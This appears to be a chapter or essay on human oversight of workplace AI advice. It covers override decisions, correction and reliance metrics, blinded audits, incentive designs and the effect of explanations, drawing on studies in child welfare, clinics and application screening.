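The fault in the Allegheny County child-welfare tool shows what people can do when a system goes wrong in a way they can recognise. To find out whether staff notice errors, researchers would normally have to show them false scores, which would be unethical with real reports of child abuse. In Allegheny, staff saw false scores by accident. Some database queries returned zeros in place of real figures, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Staff didn't know about the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could later recalculate the scores.

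This came close to a natural experiment. The researchers could compare correctly scored reports with incorrectly scored ones that displayed similar scores. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent nearly 60% of reports to investigation if the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise. The visits suggest that staff had good reason to treat these reports differently. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Staff also picked out families who belonged in the highest-risk group, and investigated them at much the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

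Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, they were more likely to decline an investigation if the software had wrongly marked it as mandatory, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Because of the extra effort, they may have noticed more errors than they acted on.

The fault didn't affect cases at random, however, and most of the errors were small. Some scores also differed because the facts changed as a case developed, for instance when staff identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Even the recalculated score was only an estimate, though a better one. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people hired since then might find it harder to work without it.

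After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigations that ended without any services for the family fell from 63% to 56%. Staff seem to have benefited from the tool while correcting some of its worst errors, and the study does not show that they would have done better without it.

The hotline staff had an advantage over the bail judges because they could still look up information that the tool had lost, and so could see that the score didn't fit the records. A judge who disagrees with a risk score is usually making a different guess about the future, which can't be checked against any record.

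### Why knowing something extra isn't enough

People with useful private information can still make an algorithm's advice worse, because they also override it when that information doesn't matter. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this habit *naïve advice weighting* in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. A person averages their own estimate with the algorithm's, using about the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

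Suppose a grocer's software forecasts sales of 100 cases of fruit every week. The forecast is right in ordinary weeks, but it doesn't account for festivals, when the store sells 160. The store manager correctly predicts 160 in festival weeks but predicts only 80 in ordinary weeks. The table shows the average error, in cases, for four ways of using the forecast.

| What the manager does | Festival one week in ten | Festival every other week |
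|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 6 | 30 |
| Always goes halfway between the two estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Always uses their own estimate | 18 | 10 |
| Follows the software but adds 60 for a festival | 0 | 0 |

When festivals are rare, a manager who always settles halfway between the software's recommendation and their own judgment makes twice the error of one who never overrides the software, despite knowing something valuable. The manager gives the software too little weight in ordinary weeks and too much in festival weeks. A compliance target would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

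In an online experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Naïve weighting raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In a third experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of what they alone knew cut errors by 34%.

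Overconfidence can also lead people to reject good advice. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information rather than because they distrusted the AI.

People can also treat two opinions as separate evidence when both come from the same facts. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this *correlation neglect*. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a growth is cancer, and a scan raises that to 75%. An AI reads the same scan and also estimates 75%. If the two had used independent evidence, the chance would now be 90%. But if the AI noticed only what the doctor had noticed, the chance is still 75%. A doctor who believes it is 90% may be too quick to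 dismiss a later test that points the other way.

### Does this hold for newer models?

Most of this evidence concerns older predictive tools. Zara's software dates from 2008, and the bail algorithm adds up points for things like previous arrests. A 2026 experiment with a language model also supports following the advice, but raises a new worry about errors that look well supported.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a tool that searches medical texts and answers questions with citations. For the experiment, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model that a clinic can download and run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and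 could then change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the researchers' counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all of its answers. In 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these cases, while the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141.

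That result strongly supports compliance, but the setting favoured it. The physicians couldn't examine or question a patient, so they had no private information about the case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

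CORA's citations also made some errors harder to reject. When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, older risk scores gave only a number, while a language model can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which may make its remaining errors harder to recognise even as they become rarer.

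### When enforced compliance helps

Whether an employer should enforce compliance depends partly on how often the system is wrong. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one. A worker then has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to reject a right one, or their overrides will do more harm than good. More generally, letting people override improves decisions when:

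**share of wrong advice corrected ÷ share of right advice rejected > (right advice ÷ wrong advice) × (harm from a mistaken override ÷ harm from an uncorrected error)**

The table applies this to three studies that counted the outcomes, assuming for now that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

| | Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Medication alerts (Park and colleagues) |
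|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that was wrong | 25% | 12.5% | 93% |
| Wrong advice corrected | 39% | 34% | 98% |
| Right advice rejected | 28% | 10% | 53% |
| **Ratio needed** | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.08 |
| **Actual ratio** | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The physicians were much better than the car buyers at telling good advice from bad, but they needed to be, because CORA was wrong less often. In both studies, people would have done better to follow every recommendation. The Seoul doctors rejected about half of the few alerts that were right, but forcing them to obey every alert would have led to much worse decisions, because nearly all the alerts were wrong. In the earlier invented example of a thousand recommendations, the ordinary workers' ratio was 12 and they needed 11.5, so their corrections barely outweighed their mistakes.

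Better models raise the standard for overriding. CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of similar questions correctly when it used GPT-5 instead of Llama 4 Scout, which would raise the ratio needed from 7 to about 13. Models that can read notes and listen to calls may also have access to facts that only the worker used to know. An employer that gives workers wide discretion based on their performance with an older tool may need to test their performance again with the new one.

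Workers can meet a high standard if the system's errors cluster in cases they can recognise, because they can then reject most of the wrong advice without rejecting much of the right advice. The hotline staff could do this when a score didn't fit the family's records, and the car-parts merchants did it for products with growing sales. When wrong advice looks like right advice, as a wrong answer with a convincing citation does, workers can catch more errors only by also rejecting more good advice.

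An employer can use different rules for different cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that the best policy in their setting is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give the uncertain ones to people, who still see the AI's prediction. A compliance target usually works less well because it puts the same pressure on workers to follow the AI whether it is confident or uncertain.

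Whether following the system is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The physicians in the CORA experiment made 67 mistaken overrides and 31 correct ones. Using their own judgement would still have been the better choice if the average system error, left uncorrected, did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as the average mistaken override. That could easily be true if the system's errors were missed melanomas and the mistaken overrides only led to unnecessary creams, but a multiple-choice test counts both equally.

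The harm from a mistaken override sometimes depends on its direction. A hotline worker who wrongly orders an investigation puts a family through an unnecessary and possibly frightening visit, while one who wrongly dismisses a report may leave a child in danger. When De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the hotline, staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation for the highest scores, but they could order one for a low-scoring family on their own. The county could therefore restrict the overrides it considered most dangerous and still let staff act when the tool had missed something.

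## Measuring whether overrides were right

An employer can't sensibly decide how much discretion to allow without knowing how often workers catch bad advice and how often they reject good advice. A compliance rate mixes the two together, but a pair of rates can separate them:

**correction rate = correct overrides ÷ all wrong recommendations**

**right-advice rate = right advice followed ÷ all right recommendations**

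The table applies both rates to the earlier invented example, in which 80 of a thousand recommendations were wrong.

| | Unscored workers | More careful unscored workers | Scored workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 90.6% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| **Correction rate** | 60% | 60% | 12.5% |
| **Right-advice rate** | 95.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

An employer needs both rates, because a worker can get a perfect right-advice rate by following everything. Someone who overrides 30% of recommendations at random will reject about 30% of the wrong ones and follow about 70% of the right ones. If there are only two possible answers, anyone who overrides at random will have rates that add up to about 100%. A higher total means the worker can tell good advice from bad. The total is 155% for the ordinary unscored workers and 112% for the scored ones.

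The used-car buyers whom Mishra and colleagues studied reached only 111% (39% plus 72%). Explanations didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. They corrected 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the worker would have done alone

These rates measure how many errors get through, but not whether the advice caused them. A worker who follows a wrong recommendation may have abandoned a better idea or may have been about to make the same mistake.

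Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by recording a person's answer before and after they see the advice. They leave out cases where the first answer already matched the advice, and calculate two measures from the rest:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

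relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a system gives a worker 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| Worker's first answer | System right (80 cases) | System wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60, and the worker keeps all of them | 12, and the worker keeps 9 |
| Wrong | 20, and the worker switches in 10 | 8, and the worker keeps all of them |

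The right-advice rate is 87.5% (70 of 80), but relative AI reliance is 50% (10 of 20), because the worker had already reached the right answer in most of the cases where the system was right. The correction rate is 45% (9 of 20), while relative self-reliance is 75% (9 of 12). Managers should use the correction rate to see how many errors reach customers, but designers need relative self-reliance to see whether the advice leads people to abandon good decisions.

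Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed (72% and 69%).

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also ask whether people follow the AI too often or in the wrong cases. Suppose a worker and a system disagree in 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right each time. The system is right in 45 of 50 routine cases but only 15 of 50 unusual ones. The worker follows it in 40 of the routine cases and 30 of the unusual ones.

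| How the worker chooses | Times the worker follows the system | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 100 | 60 |
| Follows it in routine cases only | 50 | 80 |
| Follows it 70 times, choosing the best 70 | 70 | 72 |
| What the worker actually does | 70 | 60 |

The worker makes 20 fewer right decisions than the ideal. Eight of these are what Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, which comes from following the system too often. The other 12 are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. A target that led the worker to follow the system exactly 50 times could recover at most the 8 decisions lost to over-reliance.

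Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

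Each measure requires an employer to know more than the last.

| Measure | What the employer has to know |
|---|---|
| Compliance rate | What the system recommended and what the worker did |
| Correction rate and right-advice rate | Also the right action, for samples of both accepted and overridden advice |
| Relative reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | Also what the worker would have done without the advice |
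| Reliance and discrimination loss (Guo and colleagues) | Also how much each result is worth, and how often the system beats the worker in each kind of case |

Researchers can usually meet these requirements because they choose tasks with known answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments that measured when people relied on AI correctly, and 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers. In most workplaces, somebody first has to find out the right answer.

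### A review of 1,000 red alerts

Some of the best evidence of this kind from a real workplace comes from Penda's clinics. As part of the trial of patient outcomes there, Agweyu and colleagues asked a panel of six family physicians to review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The panel judged whether each alert was safe and appropriate, and whether the clinician's response was justified.

| Panel's view of the alert | Clinician followed it fully | Partly | Not at all | Total |
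|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **Total** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| **Response justified** | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the bad alerts (17 of 42) and 22% of the good ones (206 of 918), so they had some ability to tell them apart. But good alerts were so much more common that most rejections (206 of 223) were still mistakes. Rejecting those 223 alerts was better than following them only if following a bad alert did more than about 12 times as much harm as ignoring a good one.

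The right-advice rate is 20% if an auditor counts only the alerts that clinicians fully followed, and 78% if the auditor also counts those they partly followed. An alert may contain several suggestions, and a clinician could sensibly take one and leave another. But the panel judged only 86 of the 573 partial responses justified.

Without incentives to follow the tool, clinicians in the trial disregarded a lot of good advice. Penda's managers therefore have good reason to urge clinicians to take red alerts more seriously.

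A target of zero unresolved alerts would go too far, though, because it would press clinicians to satisfy the 42 bad alerts along with the 918 good ones. The panel considered 11 of those 42 clearly unsafe and inappropriate, and clinicians had completely rejected 6 of them. A clinician who rejected only the bad alerts would leave about 4% unresolved and would rank below a colleague who satisfied every alert. A target of 4% wouldn't solve the problem, because a clinician could also meet it by rejecting good alerts.

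The panel had to read the advice to rate it, and a confident explanation may have swayed some of the doctors. The review also covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool stayed green when it should have turned red.

### Designing an audit

An employer can reduce both problems with a *blinded audit*, in which the judges don't know what the system recommended or whether the worker used it. An audit could work as follows.

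1. The auditor draws one random sample of recommendations that workers accepted and another of those they overrode.
2. The auditor removes the recommendation, the worker's name and any sign of how the worker responded.
3. A qualified judge says what the right action would have been, given the facts available at the time.
4. The auditor compares the judge's answer with the recommendation and with what the worker did.
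5. The worker can then add facts that the record lacks, and the auditor notes whether they change the verdict.

The last step protects a driver who postponed a stop until the afternoon because a water main had burst. A reviewer who saw only the map would call that override a mistake.

The sample of accepted recommendations has to be fairly large because errors among them may be rare. If 4% are wrong, an auditor who wants to find ten errors should expect to check 250 cases (10 ÷ 0.04). A sample of 50 would contain no errors about 13% of the time, and a manager might then conclude that the system was working perfectly.

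The auditor also has to scale each sample up to the group it came from. Suppose workers accept 4,750 of 5,000 recommendations and override 250. The auditor reviews all the overrides and finds that 100 were correct, then reviews 250 of the accepted recommendations and finds ten errors. At that rate, all 4,750 accepted recommendations would contain about 190 errors, so workers corrected about 100 of 290 errors, or 34%. Without scaling, the auditor would count only 110 errors and put the correction rate at 91%. The 34% estimate is still rough, because ten errors in a sample of 250 are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 7%. The correction rate could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 49%.

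Shadow mode can capture the worker's own decision before any advice, which an audit of ordinary records usually lacks. Judges can then focus on cases where the worker and the system disagreed, and check a smaller sample where they agreed, since both may have been wrong. Shadow mode can't show whether workers would correct the system's errors, because they never see its advice. It also withholds useful warnings, as it did from the clinician at Penda whose patient with chest pain died. An employer might therefore use it before launch, or briefly for a small share of low-risk cases.

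Employers can also check outcomes, such as whether a parcel arrived on time or a patient came back. This works best when results arrive quickly, and employers need to check accepted advice as well as overrides. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, since a sensible treatment can fail. Some outcomes are also missing because the decision itself determines which results can be observed, a problem known as selective labels.

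An employer can sometimes fill those gaps by checking cases where nobody acted. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those whose doctor hadn't ordered a test. The results could reveal illnesses that both the staff and the AI had missed.

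### Why the judge has to be independent

AI could make audits much cheaper, but an AI judge may tend to favor the same answers as the system it judges. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the same kind of records that doctors rated in the 2025 Penda study. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

| Fall in errors among clinicians with AI Consult | Blinded doctors | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
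|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

On treatment, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a much larger benefit than the doctors' ratings did. One possible reason is that clinicians had changed their records to meet GPT-4o's criteria, and GPT-4.1, a related model, rated the same changes highly. If an employer judges overrides with a model related to the one giving the advice, an override might be counted as a mistake simply because both models gave the same answer.

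But the doctors' inconsistency could also explain some of the gap. Suppose a tool cuts the true error rate from 40% to 32%, a relative fall of 20%. If judges miss 20% of errors and wrongly find fault with 20% of good visits, they will report error rates of 44% and 39%, a relative fall of only 11%. On patient histories, the AI graders also agreed with the doctors at least as well as the doctors agreed with one another. The study can't show which judges were closer to the truth, so it is safest to check an AI grader against blinded human reviewers before relying on it.

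An organisation's own staff may not be independent enough either. After Penda introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in 2024, its quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review, in which a panel of trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

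If 7.8% of the quality team's cases had contained harmful advice, the probability of finding none in 100 would have been less than one in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two groups may have defined harm differently, or the tool or the way clinicians used it may have changed between the audits. Penda's staff may also have been more forgiving of a tool they had helped to build. Some of them co-wrote the later paper, but a panel of physicians made the judgements in it.

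A record that the AI has improved can mislead even a blinded, independent doctor. In the Nigerian study, health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and then revised the plan. Doctors at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then rated both versions without knowing which was which. Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to rate some of the plans from the written notes alone.

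The academic physicians preferred the plans written with AI help. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the laboratory tests showed mixed results. The AI led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. Health workers followed about a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

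These health workers had less training than a doctor and were seeing some patients they would normally have referred, so other staff might choose better. But the academic physicians' mistake could happen anywhere. A call transcript won't show the customer's flooded kitchen, nor a delivery log the locked gate. At least some of the judges in an audit need to gather facts for themselves, by phoning the customer, visiting the street or examining the patient.

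### Cost, disagreement and small samples

Audits like these take a lot of staff time. If two people each spend ten minutes on every case, reviewing 250 accepted recommendations and 250 overrides takes about 167 hours. An employer can reduce that time by auditing only a few times a year and concentrating on the decisions that could do the most harm. It can also have an AI grader sort the cases first, as long as people check random samples of both the cases it flags and the cases it passes.

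Experts also disagree. At Penda, two doctors independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their treatment scores on a five-point scale were within one point of each other in 67% of cases. Their agreement on whether there had been a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The verdict on a single override may therefore depend on which doctor reviews it.

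Judges' mistakes can also distort the correction rate when errors are rare. Suppose ten of 250 accepted recommendations are wrong. A judge who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good recommendations will flag 8 real errors and 12 good recommendations. That doubles the apparent number of accepted errors, which makes the system look less accurate and the workers look worse at correcting it. If a second judge of the same ability reviews the 20 flagged cases, about seven will remain, nearly all of them real errors. This works only if the judges don't tend to make the same mistakes.

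Small samples are a bigger obstacle to scoring individuals. A worker who receives 200 recommendations a month, 4% of them wrong, has only eight errors to catch. Someone who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch two or fewer in about one month in seven, and six or more just as often. A manager who ranked staff each month would reward and punish many of them for luck.

An auditor would need about 96 wrong recommendations to estimate one worker's correction rate to within ten percentage points, and this worker would take a year to receive that many. The auditor would also have to judge all 2,400 of the year's recommendations to find them. Pooling results across a team gives a usable figure much sooner and can show which kinds of bad advice workers tend to miss. Supervisors can still use individual cases for coaching by discussing a mistaken override with the worker without scoring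 it.

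## Changing the workflow and the pay so that people still correct the system

An audit can show that workers let too many errors through, but it won't make them catch more. Dropping the compliance score would help by removing a reason to stay quiet. But people also accept bad advice because checking is tiring, they see the advice before forming their own view, or a fluent explanation persuades them. An employer can address each of these causes, although few of the remedies have been properly tested in workplaces.

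| Change | Problem it addresses | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for independent work | Checking takes effort that nobody pays for | Online experiment |
| Judgement before advice | The advice shapes the worker's first opinion | Experiments; some clinics work this way but haven't compared it with the alternative |
| Advice aimed at people's mistakes | The system repeats what workers already know | Online experiment |
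| Plainer explanations | A persuasive text prevents a correct override | Field experiment with real applications |
| Protected overrides | Workers fear blame, and developers never hear of errors | Aviation, for incident reports |
| Planted errors | Real errors are too rare to keep people checking | Simulation for AI advice; airports, for baggage screening |

### Paying for independent work

A sensible worker may follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* explains why with a short calculation. Working out an answer takes effort, accepting the AI's answer takes almost none, and a right answer usually pays the same either way. The worker therefore does better to accept whenever:

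**AI's chance of being right ≥ worker's chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)**

Suppose a right answer earns 10, a wrong one carries no penalty, and solving the problem takes effort worth 2. A worker who would be right 80% of the time will accept the advice of any AI that is right at least 60% of the time. A bonus of 2.5 for a correct independent answer would remove this bias towards the AI, since an 80% chance of 2.5 is worth 2, the same as the effort.

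The researchers tested two such bonuses on 180 people recruited online, in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. The "static" group earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The "dynamic" group also earned 3p, plus 6p if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 in these payments.

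| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it on images that people usually judge better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers on images that people usually judge better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
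| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The dynamic bonus directed people's effort fairly well. They accepted the AI's answer on 10% of the images that carried a bonus and on 45% of those that didn't. The static bonus paid for independent work even when the AI was confident and probably right, so many people clicked "solve" and typed the answer they had just seen. Some of those matching answers must have been honest agreement, because 17% occurred in the group that had nothing to gain from it. But several participants said they copied the AI's answer for the money.

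The bonuses' effect on accuracy is much less certain than their effect on behaviour. Overall accuracy changed by only about 0.1 standard deviations in either bonus group. The researchers call these differences statistically significant, but their test statistics imply thousands of participants per group. With 60 per group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. So could the dynamic group's larger gain of 0.25 standard deviations on the images that people judge better. The drop in acceptance is too big to dismiss as chance, at 1.3 standard deviations for the dynamic bonus and 1.6 for the static one.

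The dynamic bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people finished fewer images. Using it at work would require a confidence score that matches how often the AI is correct, and a way to find out which answers were right. It would do nothing about errors the AI makes with high confidence, because those cases carry no bonus. An insurer that tried it with a length-of-stay forecast might get careful review of low-confidence forecasts and none of a forecast that was confident but wrong.

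### Judgement before advice

An employer can also ask workers to record their own decisions before the software shows its recommendations. Workers can then compare the advice with their own decisions, and the employer has evidence of what they would have done alone.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that measures making people think first reduce over-reliance, compared with showing them the advice and an explanation straight away. But people like these measures less, and some of the measures take longer. If making a judgement before seeing the advice takes 20 seconds, a worker who handles 200 recommendations a day will spend more than an hour on these judgements. Asking for one in a random tenth of cases would take about seven minutes a day and still show the employer how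 the advice changes decisions, but it would guard against hasty acceptance only in those cases.

Penda's clinicians already work in roughly this order, because AI Consult comments only after they have entered a diagnosis or treatment. The health workers in the Nigerian study also wrote a care plan before the language model gave feedback. Neither study compared this order with showing the advice first, so they show that it is workable in a busy clinic but not that it reduces over-reliance. The longer visits at Penda don't show how much time this order adds, because clinicians were also reading alerts and writing fuller notes.

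Answering first doesn't make people good at choosing between their own answer and the machine's, and it can lead them to defend their own. The dermatology physicians who used CORA answered every question before seeing its advice, and they would still have done better to accept all of it.

Workers under time pressure may also enter any answer just to see the recommendation. And if managers can compare first and final answers, some workers will stick to a wrong first answer to avoid looking unsure, as Almog's freelancers seem to have done when an HR specialist could see how often they switched. Employers should therefore use first answers to evaluate the system and keep them out of appraisals.

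### Advice aimed at people's mistakes

Developers usually build a system to be right as often as possible by itself, but that isn't always the best system for somebody who already knows part of the answer. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested the difference with an online hiring game that 1,083 people completed.

Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. The participant knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information, used perfectly, would give the right decision 76% of the time.

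The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring every type except A because that was the most accurate rule it could follow alone. The "complementary" algorithm differed only in also recommending against type E. Type E applicants were worth hiring overall, but only because some of them were engineers. Most of those in sales and communications, where people needed help, were bad hires.

| | Right decisions | Recommendations followed |
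|---|---|---|
| No advice | 69.5% | – |
| Ordinary algorithm | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% | 74.4% |

People made better decisions with the complementary algorithm, even though they followed it less. They could see when an applicant was an engineer, and they often ignored advice to reject one. A manager who chose between the two systems by compliance rate would pick the worse one. A compliance target would do further damage by pressing people to follow the software's advice and reject good engineers, when its designers were relying on them to object.

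Two other versions gave no recommendation for some personality types, which left people to decide those cases themselves. People made the right decision 78.8% of the time with one version and 80.1% with the other. In theory, one of these should have beaten the complementary algorithm, but McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its complexity made people's decisions worse.

The game was unusually favourable to this approach. Participants had a chart of the whole applicant pool, and the designers knew what each side could see. A hospital or retailer would have to find out where its staff go wrong, perhaps by studying decisions they made without advice, and repeat the exercise as staff changed. New employees who didn't know that the system was designed for staff to handle the engineers would follow some poor recommendations.

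A simpler approach is to tell staff which cases need their attention. MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, deployed a tool to help staff screen applications. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool estimated each application's chance of advancing and sorted the pile into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". This at least flags some cases as unclear, but like the dynamic bonus, it relies on the system making most of its mistakes in cases where its confidence is low.

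### When an explanation prevents a correct override

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports research in which written explanations suppressed "productive overrides", where a person rightly rejects a flawed recommendation. Many employers expect the opposite, that an explanation will help staff notice bad advice.

That article is based on a field experiment at MIT Solve, which Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real applications to a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some decisions were made without AI. For others, screeners saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application, either alone or with written reasons.

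In an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), screeners who received AI advice, with or without written reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application than those who received none. Written reasons made no difference when the advice was to fail an application on a factual criterion. When the criterion was subjective, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it included reasons. That may be because they could check a factual objection against the application but not a well-phrased opinion. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

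The extra compliance didn't improve decisions, which the researchers measured against those of an independent expert panel. Two versions of their paper differ on the effect of the explanations. In the conference version, screeners did better with AI than without it, and explanations made no further difference. In the newer version, which Wright quotes, only recommendations without explanations improved decisions, and explanations led screeners to reject substantially more ideas that the panel would have advanced. The panel could also have been wrong about some of those ideas, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

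Screeners who clicked around more when the AI failed an application on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen written reasons. But Lane and colleagues didn't assign people to click, so some may have disagreed first and then looked for support. The finding therefore doesn't establish that employers should make people engage more.

Explanations can also increase overrides without improving them. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender rather than factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate.

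Some explanations are worth keeping because they are easy to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than doing the task themselves. For the produce manager whose software recommended ordering 14 cases of strawberries, "stock on hand: 4 cases" would be more useful than a paragraph about seasonal demand, because the manager could see nine cases in the back room. The system could also give arguments on both sides. Buçinca and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which people who saw evidence both for and against a claim relied less on a language model's wrong answers.

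With explanations, the employer or vendor is more likely than the worker to game the measure. If a company tests several versions of an explanation and keeps the one that raises acceptance most, it will select for persuasive writing. It needs to compare how often people correct wrong advice under each version.

### What happens after an override

When a worker objects, the employer can either learn from the objection or make the worker regret it. A better procedure could have four steps.

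1. The worker picks a reason from a short list, such as "the data are wrong", "something happened today" or "I disagree", and can add a note.
2. The employer doesn't penalise a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong, unless the worker was dishonest or reckless.
3. Somebody who can change the data or the model reviews the reasons.
4. That person tells the worker what they found and whether anything will change.

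The reason code would help the company distinguish between the three drivers who postponed the same stop. The one who found a mapping fault would choose "the data are wrong", the one stopped by a burst water main would choose "something happened today", and the one who disliked driving past a customer's door would choose "I disagree". The company could then correct the map, leave the second driver alone and explain the route to the third.

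Allegheny County's written reasons and the key that UPS staff could press to report a puzzling route each cover part of this procedure. Neither organisation ran a trial to isolate the effect of reasons, protection or replies on how well workers override the system.

A similar key would help even where an employer insists that staff follow the system. A worker could press it to record "I followed this, but I think it was wrong". The customer or patient would still get the bad decision, but the worker would no longer appear in the log to have agreed with it.

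Aviation has protected people who report problems for much longer. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents.

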